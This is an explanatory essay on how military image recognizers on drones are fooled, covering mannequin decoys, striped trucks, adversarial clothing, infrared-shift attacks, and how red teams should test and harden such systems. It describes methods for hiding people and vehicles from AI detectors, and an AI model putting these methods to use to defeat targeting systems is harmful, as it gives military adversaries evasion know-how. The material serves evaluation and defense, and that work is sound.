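In early November 2026, the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of roadside positions in occupied Ukraine where mannequins in military gear stood in for soldiers. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026), the decoys imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones. The channel's analysts thought they were "likely" meant to counter drones that find and attack targets on their own. Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) adds little independent evidence, because it appeared a day later with a picture from the same channel.

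The footage shows that the mannequins exist, but not whether they were meant to fool people or machines, since a mannequin in uniform can deceive either. Another Russian decoy from the same period seems to have been meant for people. According to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, Ukrainian drone operators came across dummy weapons left in plain view near real equipment that was much better hidden. Militarnyi gives no count of drones that attacked a mannequin, and such a count would mean little without knowing whether a person or a machine had chosen the target.

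A mannequin dressed as a soldier could fool a network that identifies soldiers by helmets, uniforms and body shape, because it really has all three. To reject the mannequin, the network would need other evidence, such as body heat or movement over several minutes.

### When conspicuous paint is a mistake

A striped truck stands out to anyone who looks at it, so The War Zone argues that the paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. This drawback matters more if people watch the video themselves than if they wait for the software to flag something.

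Suppose a detector flags 80% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones. An operator who watches the video all the time notices 20% of plain trucks without help, and 60% of striped ones. If the two work independently, together they find

plain trucks: 1 − (0.2 × 0.8) = 84%

striped trucks: 1 − (0.6 × 0.4) = 76%

The paint barely helps. But if the same operator oversees five drones and watches each one a fifth of the time, she notices only 4% of plain trucks and 12% of striped ones. The total share detected is then 81% for plain trucks and 47% for striped ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same paint could be nearly useless against one drone unit and very effective against another. The more an army relies on the recognizer, the less the enemy risks by using paint that stands out to people.

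Infrared cameras may also be less affected, especially at longer wavelengths, where they mainly record the heat that a vehicle gives off. The engine stays warm whatever the pattern, though stripes could still show up faintly because black paint heats up more than white paint in the sun. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the London defense institute, adds that the result depends on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the truck's crew also uses thermal camouflage. The paint has to defeat both cameras if the software reports a truck when either one finds it, but only the ordinary camera if the software requires both to agree.

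The War Zone also suggests that Ukraine could train a drone to look for the stripes. Nothing else on the road looks like them, so the drone could identify a Russian truck more reliably by its stripes than by its shape. Russia could respond by repainting its trucks or by painting stripes on civilian ones. A detector that relied on stripes would then direct attacks at civilians.

### People fall for decoys too

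A fair test compares a recognizer that misses a person under a box with real analysts, who also make mistakes. During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian forces in Kosovo used decoys widely. Haun (2019), who flew 28 missions there in an A-10 attack aircraft, writes in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that decoys are difficult to tell from real targets at medium altitude. Pilots often attacked whatever they found, and if the target vanished when the bomb hit, it had probably been a decoy. Haun defends this practice because targets were rare and bombs were plentiful. A pilot who bombed a decoy therefore hadn't always mistaken it for a real target.

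Nobody knows how often the decoys worked. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) gives NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled artillery. Investigators found wrecks for 26 and other evidence for 67. Of the rest, 19 were duplicate reports, 60 could not be confirmed and 9 had hit decoys. Without the duplicates, at least 9 of 162 strikes, or 6%, hit decoys. If every unconfirmed strike also hit a decoy, the share would be 43%. Even the confirmed hits are disputed. Serbia admitted losing only 13 tanks. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, rejects that figure, arguing that Serbian troops had weeks to remove damaged vehicles. An association that supports the US Air Force publishes the magazine.

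Haun himself made a mistake that involved no decoy. On May 12, 1999, he saw muddy tracks leading from military earthworks to a long metal building. A Predator drone had spotted Serbian vehicles moving into a similar building the day before, so he concluded that this one held tanks and bombed it. Eleven years later, he visited the site and learned from the family who lived there that the tanks had left the day before the strike. The building had held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. Haun had relied on the surroundings instead of the object, much as a network may rely on the concrete under a launcher. Until that visit, he had believed the strike succeeded, because nobody had told him otherwise.

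The pilots in Kosovo searched from more than 10,000 feet, under fire, with binoculars and old maps, while people came close enough to the Squad X sensor to touch it. These conditions differ too much for the two cases to show whether people or machines are easier to fool. A test of that would have to give both the same pictures and the same amount of time.

In one experiment of this kind, described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed changes to photographs to mislead ten networks at once. They first gave the networks an extra layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as human vision does. The changes amounted to 32 of 255 brightness steps, enough for people to notice. Then 38 people saw pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by flickering noise, and chose between two answers,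 such as "cat" and "dog".

People made more mistakes on the altered pictures. Tampering with a picture makes it harder to see, so the researchers also tested the same changes upside down, which kept their strength but no longer matched them to the picture. People made fewer mistakes than with the changes the right way up. In another version, neither answer was right. For example, people shown an airplane altered toward "dog" had to choose between "cat" and "dog". People picked the answer the change was designed to produce more often than chance.

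These effects are small. A 2023 follow-up with many of the same researchers, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues), puts the increase in errors over the upside-down version at 4 to 9 percentage points. By comparison, attacks in the 2018 study succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that the researchers hadn't used to compute the changes.

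Elsayed and colleagues found that the altered pictures generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time, but the follow-up found a slight influence even then. People compared two altered copies of the same picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. They agreed with the networks 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Many of these pictures didn't show a cat in the first place, so the alterations slightly influenced people's guesses without making them mistake what was there.

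The experiments give a reason to record how long human reviewers look at each picture, because a reviewer with a thousand boxes to check is also hurried. They don't suggest that paint could fool a drone operator in the same way, because the changes were made in image files, and even a glance of a second or two is far longer than the fifteenth of a second used in the experiments.

### Running a trial

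The Squad X game let people choose any method and gave them a clear way to win, as any such trial must. It lacked other parts, which an evaluator can add.

The rules should restrict teams only where the threat model does. For example, a launcher must still be able to drive and fire, and nobody may cut the power to the camera. The organizers shouldn't hand out a list of approved disguises, since the trial is meant to reveal ones they haven't thought of. They should recruit people who didn't build the system and who have different kinds of experience, such as soldiers, hunters and stage designers. Some teams should know how the recognizer works and others shouldn't, so that the organizers can measure how much that knowledge helps.

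Volunteers should be rewarded for success, because those who get the same pay either way may stop after a few half-hearted attempts. But if every successful attempt is paid, teams will copy whatever worked first, such as a box. A bonus for each new method that works keeps people searching, and a larger bonus for cheap, quick methods encourages them to look for the ones an enemy would be most likely to use.

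The teams also need several rounds with feedback, so that they can learn from failed attempts instead of depending on intuition. Researchers disagree about how well people can judge what will fool a machine. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people can often predict how a machine will label pictures designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found only weak agreement between people and networks on such pictures, and near-chance agreement when the researchers controlled the choice of pictures and answers. In later rounds, the developers can retrain the recognizer and the teams can change their disguises. Haun recalls that in Kosovo the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days, so a disguise that beats only the first version of a recognizer may still be very useful to the side that uses it.

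As in a test of printed patterns, every session should include undisguised targets in the same place and light. It should also include stretches of video with no target, or the developers could win by setting the confidence threshold so low that the system reports bushes as targets. For comparison, several people who don't know what is coming should watch the same video and report what they see. Root could hear the Marines giggling under their box, but he knew about the game, and a bored guard watching silent video might have missed them too.

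Finally, the organizers should record the effort behind every attempt, including the failures. A log might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Method | Preparation | Cost | First round | Repeat trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net with branches | 1 hour | $50 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 20 |
| Cover on a frame | 6 hours | $300 | 2 of 3 | 14 of 20 |
| Painted pattern | 12 hours | $400 | 0 of 3 | Not repeated |

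Repeat trials are necessary because the best result of a first round is partly luck. A method that works 45% of the time has a 9% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If the teams try ten such methods three times each, there is about a 62% chance that at least one succeeds every time. In the log, the net beat the cover in the first round but did worse in the repeats. The records of effort matter most when everybody fails, because thirty failed attempts that took ten minutes each are much weaker evidence about a determined enemy than thirty that took a week each.

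### What thirty failures prove

If 30 independent attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. Shrestha and colleagues used the same calculation for their printed decals. For *n* failures in a row, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which here gives 10%. The tester can say that attempts of this kind probably succeed less than about one time in ten.

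Even at a success rate of 9.5% per attempt, an enemy who makes ten independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much the enemy loses when an attempt fails.

The upper limit applies only to the kinds of attempt people made. If 25 of the 30 attempts used nets and five used boxes, the upper limit is about 11% for nets and 45% for boxes. The trial sets no limit for somersaults, which nobody tried.

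The attempts also have to be independent. If three teams each try one idea ten times, the trial tests only three ideas. Even if all three fail every time, as many as 63% of the ideas such teams come up with could still work.

The same arithmetic applies to successes. Eight successes in eight attempts would put the players' success rate in the Squad X game above 69%, with 95% confidence. But the two Marines under the box made one attempt between them, and the pair who somersaulted may also have made only one. If so, there were six separate attempts, and the lower limit is 61%. The system did very badly either way, so the small number of players hardly matters here.

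The number of testers matters more when the weakness is hard to think of. Suppose one person in 20 would come up with a particular trick that always works. A team of eight who think separately has only a 34% chance of including one of them, and it takes 59 people to reach 95%. If the testers discuss their plans first, they may all settle on the same idea, so the organizers should collect everyone's first idea before letting them talk.

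## Choosing defenses and attacking them again

After a red team finds an attack that works, developers can train the recognizer on attacked images, filter the pictures it receives, add random noise or add another sensor. Each of these defenses makes the system less accurate, slower or more expensive, and gives the adversary something new to study. An evaluator therefore has to attack the repaired system again before trusting the repair.

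### Training on attacked images

The most dependable defense so far against small pixel changes is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout its training and teach it the right labels for the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal in one formula:

minimum over weights of [mean over training images of (maximum over permitted changes of the loss)]

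The maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted change that does the most damage to each image. The minimum is the developer's problem, which is to find weights that keep even this damage small. In practice, the developer alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of labeled training images.
2. Attack the network in its current state, usually with projected gradient descent, to find a damaging change for each image.
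3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

The simple recognizer that multiplies each pixel by a weight shows the effect of adversarial training. Suppose that one pixel is on average 0.02 brighter than medium gray in pictures of launchers and 0.02 darker in pictures of trucks. Ordinary training gives this pixel a small positive weight because it helps a little to tell the two apart. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can make it on average 0.01 darker than gray in the launcher pictures and 0.01 brighter in the truck pictures, so the positive weight now favors the wrong answer. A negative weight would be no better, because the attacker would push the pixel the other way. Adversarial training therefore moves the weight toward zero. A pixel that differs from gray by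 0.10 still differs by 0.07 after the attack, so it keeps its weight.

This also explains why the method usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Thousands of faint pixels can add up to useful evidence when nobody is attacking, and the hardened network has learned to ignore them.

No permitted attack could succeed if the loss were small for every permitted change, but the developer only approximates the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by attacking a handful of images from 100,000 random starting points each. The final losses were all similar, so they concluded that other attacks using the gradient probably wouldn't do much better. Later tests have largely supported this conclusion. The Mądry network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, was 46% accurate under the group's strongest attacks and still scores 44% under AutoAttack.

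Training a recognizer on altered images protects it against the kinds of changes used in training, but may not protect it against others. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, reduced a hardened digit recognizer's accuracy to zero by altering only the background.

### Nine years of progress on tiny pictures

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The top network in its April 2026 edition comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The runner-up adds a step called MeanSparse to the same network.

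| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Lowest accuracy under any known attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. A month later, in *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) named the MeanSparse version the most robust, but that ranking uses only the AutoAttack column. The best results are lower on harder image collections. With 100 categories instead of ten, the best network on RobustBench is 42.66% accurate under attack.

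Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would finish the job. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted the results to formulas such as

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, but *E* remains. For perfectly realistic artificial pictures, the remaining loss corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% under attack. Even getting there would be impractical. The record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and the researchers estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. That estimate assumes the training methods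 of 2024, and a better method could lower it.

The predicted ceiling may partly reflect a flaw in the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the record network and judged 727 to be invalid, because the attack had removed any clear sign of the original object or had drawn a different one. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people labeled all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the ceiling. However, three colleagues are a very small sample. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the human score doesn't show how people would do against an attack designed for them.

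This robustness has two drawbacks. A typical ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. The network also makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking. Papers often obscure this loss of accuracy by leaving out results for an ordinary network, so Bunzel compared 186 hardened networks with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the hardened networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

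The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 is 99.5% accurate, so the record hardened network makes over 12 times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. If the ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong, the hardened one makes fewer mistakes overall once attacks make up more than about 7% of cases. That is close to the threshold in the comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduced. This threshold applies only to attackers who can edit pixels. Against a crew with a net, the hardened network might make all the extra mistakes on ordinary pictures without resisting the attack any better.

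### Attacks designed for the defense

The MeanSparse result shows why a standard set of attacks isn't enough. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an added step that removes small variations around the average value of each internal signal. The gradient is zero within that range, as it is when a defense rounds pixel values.

Testers then used an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense. They used a smooth approximation of the added step to get around the zero gradient. Accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened to a second CIFAR-10 network with the added step and to one trained on 100 categories. The apparent gains had disappeared, though the remaining differences are too small to show that the step did any harm.

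Other defenses have lost more accuracy. One network on the leaderboard fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% under attacks computed on the hardened network it was built from. Another fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

To design an adaptive attack, the tester begins with the complete system, including any filter or voting rule, and works out which part makes ordinary attacks fail. If the system looks for a telltale sign of tampering, the tester can search for a pattern that minimizes

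detector's confidence in the real object + λ × strength of the telltale sign

where λ sets how much the attack gives up to avoid notice. Testers should also try changes that the defense's makers ruled out, such as a larger patch. If the attack fails, they still have to ask whether the defense is strong or the attack was poor. It helps to try the same attack on a weakened version of the defense, where it ought to succeed.

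### A guarantee from random noise

A mathematical proof would end this cycle of attack and repair, at least for the changes it covers. Randomized smoothing is a practical way to get one for a large classifier. The user makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard guarantee in 2019. If at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, and *p* is more than half, then no change smaller than

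*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the lowest share *p* of a bell curve. For 99%, it is 2.33.

The proof works because changing the original picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If 99% of the cloud is on the correct side of a boundary, the best case for the attacker is a flat boundary perpendicular to the cloud's path. Even then, the cloud has to move 2.33σ before half of it is on the wrong side. The proof doesn't depend on the network's gradient or the attacker's skill.

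However, the certificate covers only a small distance. Suppose that σ is 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, and that *p* is 99%. Then *R* is 0.58, where distance is again the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a color picture, this allows a change of 0.0015 each, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Changing just one of those numbers from zero to full brightness moves the picture a distance of 1, which is outside the guarantee, and a printed patch moves it much farther. The classifier may still label such pictures correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

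The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same. If the classifier consistently calls a launcher a truck, that wrong answer can get a certificate too. Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so the user must estimate *p* from a sample, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Adding more noise lets the certificate cover larger changes but makes the picture harder to recognize. Every answer also requires running the network many times.

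### Training and filtering against patterns on objects

Defenses against patches and patterned clothing must handle large changes to part of the picture. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted adversarial training for this purpose in *PBCAT*. They rejected certified methods because those work only for tiny changes and are slow to run.

Their program picks a random square within the box around an object and divides it into 64 smaller squares. It uses the gradient to find the half of these squares where changes affect the detector most, and puts a strong pattern there. It also changes pixel values across the whole picture slightly, by up to 4/255. The square's position is random because a patch always in the same place would reveal where the box should go.

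Both kinds of change were necessary. A detector trained on patches alone did no better against a standard patch attack than one with no defense, and it almost completely failed to find people in patterned clothes. Larger training patches didn't solve the problem and could make the results worse, possibly because a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from the rest.

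In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) added a filter in front of a detector that already had ordinary adversarial training. The filter, called ASD, finds and blurs areas with unusually strong contrast. It converts the picture to gray and computes the contrast within each block of four pixels. Two pixels of brightness 0.9 beside two of 0.1 give 0.8, while two of 0.55 beside two of 0.50 give 0.05. It repeats this on coarser versions of the picture to catch larger shapes, averages the results over neighboring blocks, and blurs the areas where the average is above a threshold (0.17 at the finest scale). The detector examines the original picture and three filtered versions, and the program merges the boxes from all four.

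The table gives average precision for detecting people, counting a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. All four versions use Faster R-CNN, and every attack on a defended version took the defense into account.

| Condition | No defense | Training on small changes | PBCAT | ASD plus training on small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 96.1 |
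| Square patch | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 | 88.0 |
| Patterned clothes | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 | 70.1 |
| Clothes in camouflage colors | 0.3 | 39.6 | 56.4 | 54.6 |

The last column comes from a separate paper, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little. But both methods clearly improve on a detector trained only on small changes, and neither loses much accuracy on ordinary pictures of people. PBCAT took 44 hours to train on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for the detector trained on small changes. ASD needs no new training, but it makes the detector about two and a half times slower, which matters on a drone with a small computer.

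ASD depends heavily on the hardened detector behind it. With an ordinary detector, it scored only 15.9 against patterned clothes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a pattern faint enough to pass the filter must be a small change, which adversarial training already covers. But their proof shows only that small changes have low contrast, and a low-contrast change can still be large. A large area of one plain color, for example, has no contrast except at its edges, yet it can completely change how an object looks. The combined defense did well against patches with a narrow range of brightness, scoring 92.7, but the filter would detect very little on a plain tarpaulin covering a vehicle.

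The evidence from real clothes is more limited. Li and colleagues tried PBCAT on four existing videos and reported that it found the people in most frames. ASD with the hardened detector scored 100 on 192 frames for each of two kinds of clothing, but the hardened detector alone had scored 99 and 100. The clothes in both tests came from studies that predate PBCAT and ASD, so nobody had designed them to beat either defense.

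### One set of clothes against nine defenses

In October 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues published a much harder test using real clothing, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*. They had noticed that a defense could work well against a patch of the usual size but become useless when the patch was one and a half times as wide. A huge board would be impractical to carry around, but a shirt and trousers can cover most of the body with a pattern.

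They computed patterns on a 3D model of a person in front of several hundred backgrounds, shifting the pattern slightly at each step to allow for different body shapes. They then had the patterns printed on cloth and sewn into clothes, and filmed two actors turning in circles. They counted an attack as successful in a frame if the detector drew no correct box around the person with more than 50% confidence. They made one set of clothes to fool the undefended detector and others to fool particular defenses. For the last set, they used three versions of the detector at once: one without a defense, one with adversarial training, and one with a defense called FNC, which limits strong signals inside the network.

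The table shows how often three of these sets hid the wearer, in percent, for some of the defenses.

| Defense | Clothes designed for no defense | Clothes designed for adversarial training | Clothes designed for three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training on small changes | 5.5 | 76.6 | 64.8 |
| FNC (limits strong internal signals) | 95.3 | 46.9 | 98.4 |
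| IDBD (masks areas with unusual detail) | 25.0 | 50.8 | 69.5 |
| LGS (suppresses sharp contrasts) | 28.1 | 78.9 | 82.8 |
| Jedi (finds patches and fills them in) | 78.9 | 83.6 | 87.5 |
| NAPGuard (network that looks for patches) | 96.1 | 68.0 | 96.1 |

A tester who had only the first set of clothes would have concluded that adversarial training nearly solves the problem, because the attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time against it. Clothes designed for that defense raised the success rate to 76.6%. The last set worked at least 64.8% of the time against each of the nine defenses in the study, although seven of them weren't used to design it. NAPGuard's results match those for no defense in every column, so it apparently didn't react to the clothes.

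The last set hid its wearer from the front more than 80% of the time against every defense, but less often from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern. The study included only two actors, so its many frames count as far fewer independent trials. It also reports no filmed comparison with ordinary patterned clothes. In simulation, random patterns barely affected most of the defended detectors, which suggests that the computed design caused most of the effect.

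Neither PBCAT nor ASD was among the nine defenses, so the clothes study doesn't show that either is broken. But the same research group at Tsinghua University worked on both defenses and the clothes. Its adaptive attacks on its own defenses are better than none, but an outside team might find stronger ones. Li and colleagues argue that tests on a computer are enough, because printing and lighting usually weaken an attack. The clothes study gives a reason to doubt this. Against the last set of clothes, Jedi ranked first of the nine defenses in simulation but fifth on film, so anyone who relied on the simulation alone would have chosen the wrong defense.

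### Adding a second sensor

All of these defenses are meant to improve recognition from a single camera. RAND's researchers recommended comparing several sensors instead, because a disguise that works on one may not work on another. A pattern printed in different colors may have almost the same temperature all over, so a thermal camera may not detect it. Paint also does little to change the shape and metal parts that reflect radar.

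An adversary can attack the other sensors too, with covers that hold back heat or with the metal reflectors that RAND simulated. But each extra measure takes money and time, and all of them have to work at once. The strength of the defense also depends on how the software combines the sensors. Many detectors merge signals from the two pictures inside the network instead of analyzing each picture separately, on the assumption that an object appears in the same place in both.

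Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked that assumption in detectors that use paired visible and infrared pictures. Their program, CamoShift, covers part of the object with a patch that resembles rust, dried mud or another natural surface, and estimates how the patch would look in infrared. It then cuts the object out of the infrared picture, fills the hole with background, and pastes the object back a short distance away. The attack counts as successful only if the detector finds the object at neither position.

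On a collection of drone pictures of vehicles, the attack succeeded 64% of the time against COMO, a detector designed to merge the two kinds of picture, and cut its mean average precision from 88 to 22. Although the researchers had computed the attack on COMO, it succeeded more often against two other detectors, at rates of 78% and 87%. Adversarial training reduced the 78% rate only to 52%.

The researchers also added the parts of the attack one at a time. A basic patch without an infrared counterpart succeeded against COMO 32% of the time, and adding one raised the rate to 53%. This supports the idea that a visible disguise loses much of its effect when there is a second sensor, though 32% is still high. Making the patch look natural lowered the rate to 44%, and moving the object in the infrared picture raised it to 60%. Further tuning added the last few percentage points.

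A launcher crew couldn't easily copy this attack, so the study is better evidence that the design is fragile than that the disguise is practical. Zhu and colleagues did all of it by editing image files, and no paint will make a vehicle's heat appear several meters to one side. They compare the shift to the mismatch that arises when two cameras photograph a moving object at slightly different times. That does happen, but the adversary doesn't control the cameras' timing.

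An evaluator can check for the same fragility without an attacker by shifting one of the two pictures a few pixels and measuring accuracy again. Running a separate detector on each picture and reporting anything either one finds would avoid depending on alignment, but it would also report both detectors' false alarms. Reporting only what both detectors find would make decoys less effective but, as with the striped trucks, would make vehicles easier to hide.

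### Who does the attacking

Designing an adaptive attack has usually required an expert, and few developers have one with a strong reason to break their defenses. AI agents could make such tests routine. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that Carlini, Rando and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives an agent the code of published defenses and measures how many it can break without help. One agent broke 75% of the defenses written as exercises in clean, simple code, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. A stronger language model broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defenses (21%).

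Those figures are a poor guide to what an agent can do now, because they date from early 2025 and agents have since become far better at long programming tasks. Developers can give a current agent a large budget to attack their own defense before anybody else does. If it succeeds, they have found a weakness with little effort. They still need human attackers if it fails, because an agent that works on code and image files will not discover that a person can hide under a box.

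DARPA has moved in the same direction, from building defenses toward attacking finished systems. Its GARD program (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) funded research on defenses and shared software, including the Armory test platform, so that different teams could run the same attacks. GARD's successor, SABER, aims to create a red team that can assess AI systems as soldiers would use them on the battlefield. A shared platform makes results comparable, but developers can learn to pass a fixed set of attacks, as the MeanSparse scores show. A red team can instead choose its methods after seeing the system.

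### Matching defenses to threats

Developers most want a defense that also handles tricks they never trained it on. PBCAT is somewhat encouraging, since its training pictures contained patches and faint changes but no patterned clothes, yet it improved detection of people wearing such clothes. In the Dutch camouflage study, training on photographs with crude black bars recovered some of the accuracy lost to real nets and branches. Both results involve disguises that leave much of the object's shape visible. None of the defense studies in this section tested a person in a cardboard box or a truck disguised as a civilian one.

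| Defense | Small changes to the image file | Patches and patterned surfaces | Nets, boxes and other tricks absent from training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on small changes | Strong but incomplete protection | Some protection, much less if the pattern is designed for it | Little reason to expect protection | Expensive training, more ordinary errors |
| Randomized smoothing | Guaranteed within a very small distance | No guarantee | No guarantee | Many runs for every picture |
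| PBCAT | Included in training | Large improvement in simulation | Some carryover to clothes, otherwise untested | Longer training |
| ASD plus adversarial training | Protection comes from the training | Large improvement in simulation | Plain covers may pass the filter | About 2.5 times slower |
| Training on pictures of known disguises | Not designed for this | Helps with the kinds included | Partial carryover to similar obstructions | Collecting or generating the pictures |
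| Second sensor | Little help if the attacker can edit both files | Helps if the pattern affects only one sensor | Helps if the trick affects only one sensor | More equipment, and new errors from combining the pictures |

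## Deciding how far to rely on the output as the adversary adapts

A test score for an image recognizer starts to go out of date when the adversary reacts to the system, because the vehicles in front of the camera no longer look like those in the test, even if the software hasn't changed. Anyone who relies on the output therefore needs to estimate how long the score will stay accurate and have a way to notice when it no longer is.

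### A simple model of the race

Suppose the adversary introduces a new disguise every *T* days. The defender takes *D* days to notice that the recognizer is failing and another *R* days to retrain it and put the new version into use. The system is exposed during both periods, so

exposed share of the time = (*D* + *R*)/*T*, up to a maximum of 1

If it takes 5 days to notice a new disguise and 16 more to retrain the model, and the adversary changes the disguise every 30 days, the system is exposed for 21 days out of 30, or 70% of the time. If the adversary changes it every 14 days, the system is always exposed, because each repair arrives a week after the disguise has changed again.

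| Days to notice | Days to retrain | Exposed if the disguise changes every 30 days | Exposed if it changes every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 7 | 40% | 86% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 43% |
| 20 | 1 | 70% | 100% |

Faster retraining helps a lot in the first three rows. In the last row, the defender retrains overnight but takes 20 days to notice the problem, and so does no better than in the first row.

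An exposed system may still find some targets. If it finds 90% of launchers normally and 40% under a new disguise, and is exposed 70% of the time, its average recall is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. But the adversary chooses when to use the disguise. If an army saves it for a three-week offensive, the recognizer will be unprepared on all 21 days, even though the formula gives an exposed share of only 6% over the whole year.

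The model also assumes that every disguise works at first, that the defender always notices, and that retraining always solves the problem. It leaves out the time and effort each change takes the adversary. A crew can cut new branches in an hour, but repainting every truck in an army could easily take longer than 14 days. The model also assumes that training on one disguise doesn't help with the next, but it may. In the Dutch camouflage study, adding even crude black bars to the training photographs helped somewhat with real nets.

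### How long noticing and retraining take

Published estimates of these times are hard to compare. Todd Humphreys, the Texas researcher who commented on Russia's striped trucks, thinks the defender would need thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, according to the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). If drones brought back 200 useful pictures a day, collecting 3,000 would take 15 days, not counting the time needed to label them and train a model on them.

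DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters* describes US Central Command's search for commercial software that would let analysts build their own recognition models in seven days or less. Michael Foster, the command's chief data officer, said the usual route was slower because the military gathered requests, passed them to outside developers and waited. Schuyler Moore, then the command's chief technology officer, imagined an adversary who changes cars every day, so that a model good at finding a red Toyota has to find a white van. A seven-day cycle would be far too slow for that. Seven days was a goal the command had set for suppliers, and nobody had yet achieved it there.

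RAND's researchers were more optimistic and thought a defender could often patch a known attack easily. In their radar simulation, retraining restored nearly all of the lost precision. The Dutch team, which had to imitate real camouflage with edited photographs, recovered less than half of what its detector had lost.

These views conflict less than they seem. RAND was judging whether a repair works once the defender has examples of the attack, while Humphreys was thinking mostly about how long it takes to get those examples. A partial repair may also need fewer examples than his "thousands." In the ObjectNet experiment, a network improved noticeably with only eight new images per category.

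Measurements are scarce. Maven's contractors sometimes retrained algorithms overnight in 2022, but no armed force appears to have published a retraining time from 2025 or 2026. Ukraine's Brave1 has confirmed only that both sides keep adapting, which doesn't help to estimate *D* or *R* because each cycle could take two days or two months.

Evaluators can measure how long it takes to notice that their own system is failing against a new disguise, and how long it takes to fix it. To time the fix, they should record when somebody first reported the failure, when the new training images were ready, when the retrained recognizer passed its tests and when the last drone received it. To estimate how long noticing took, they can run the retrained recognizer on stored footage. If it finds disguised trucks in pictures taken three weeks before the first report, noticing took at least three weeks.

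### Letting the recognizer decline to answer

A recognizer would be safer during the exposed period if it could tell that a picture was unlike its training images. Programs for out-of-distribution detection try to do this by giving every picture a strangeness score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the softmax confidence, treating a low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar picture. Another common method works with the numbers inside the network:

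1. Run the training images through the network and store the list of numbers that a late layer produces for each.
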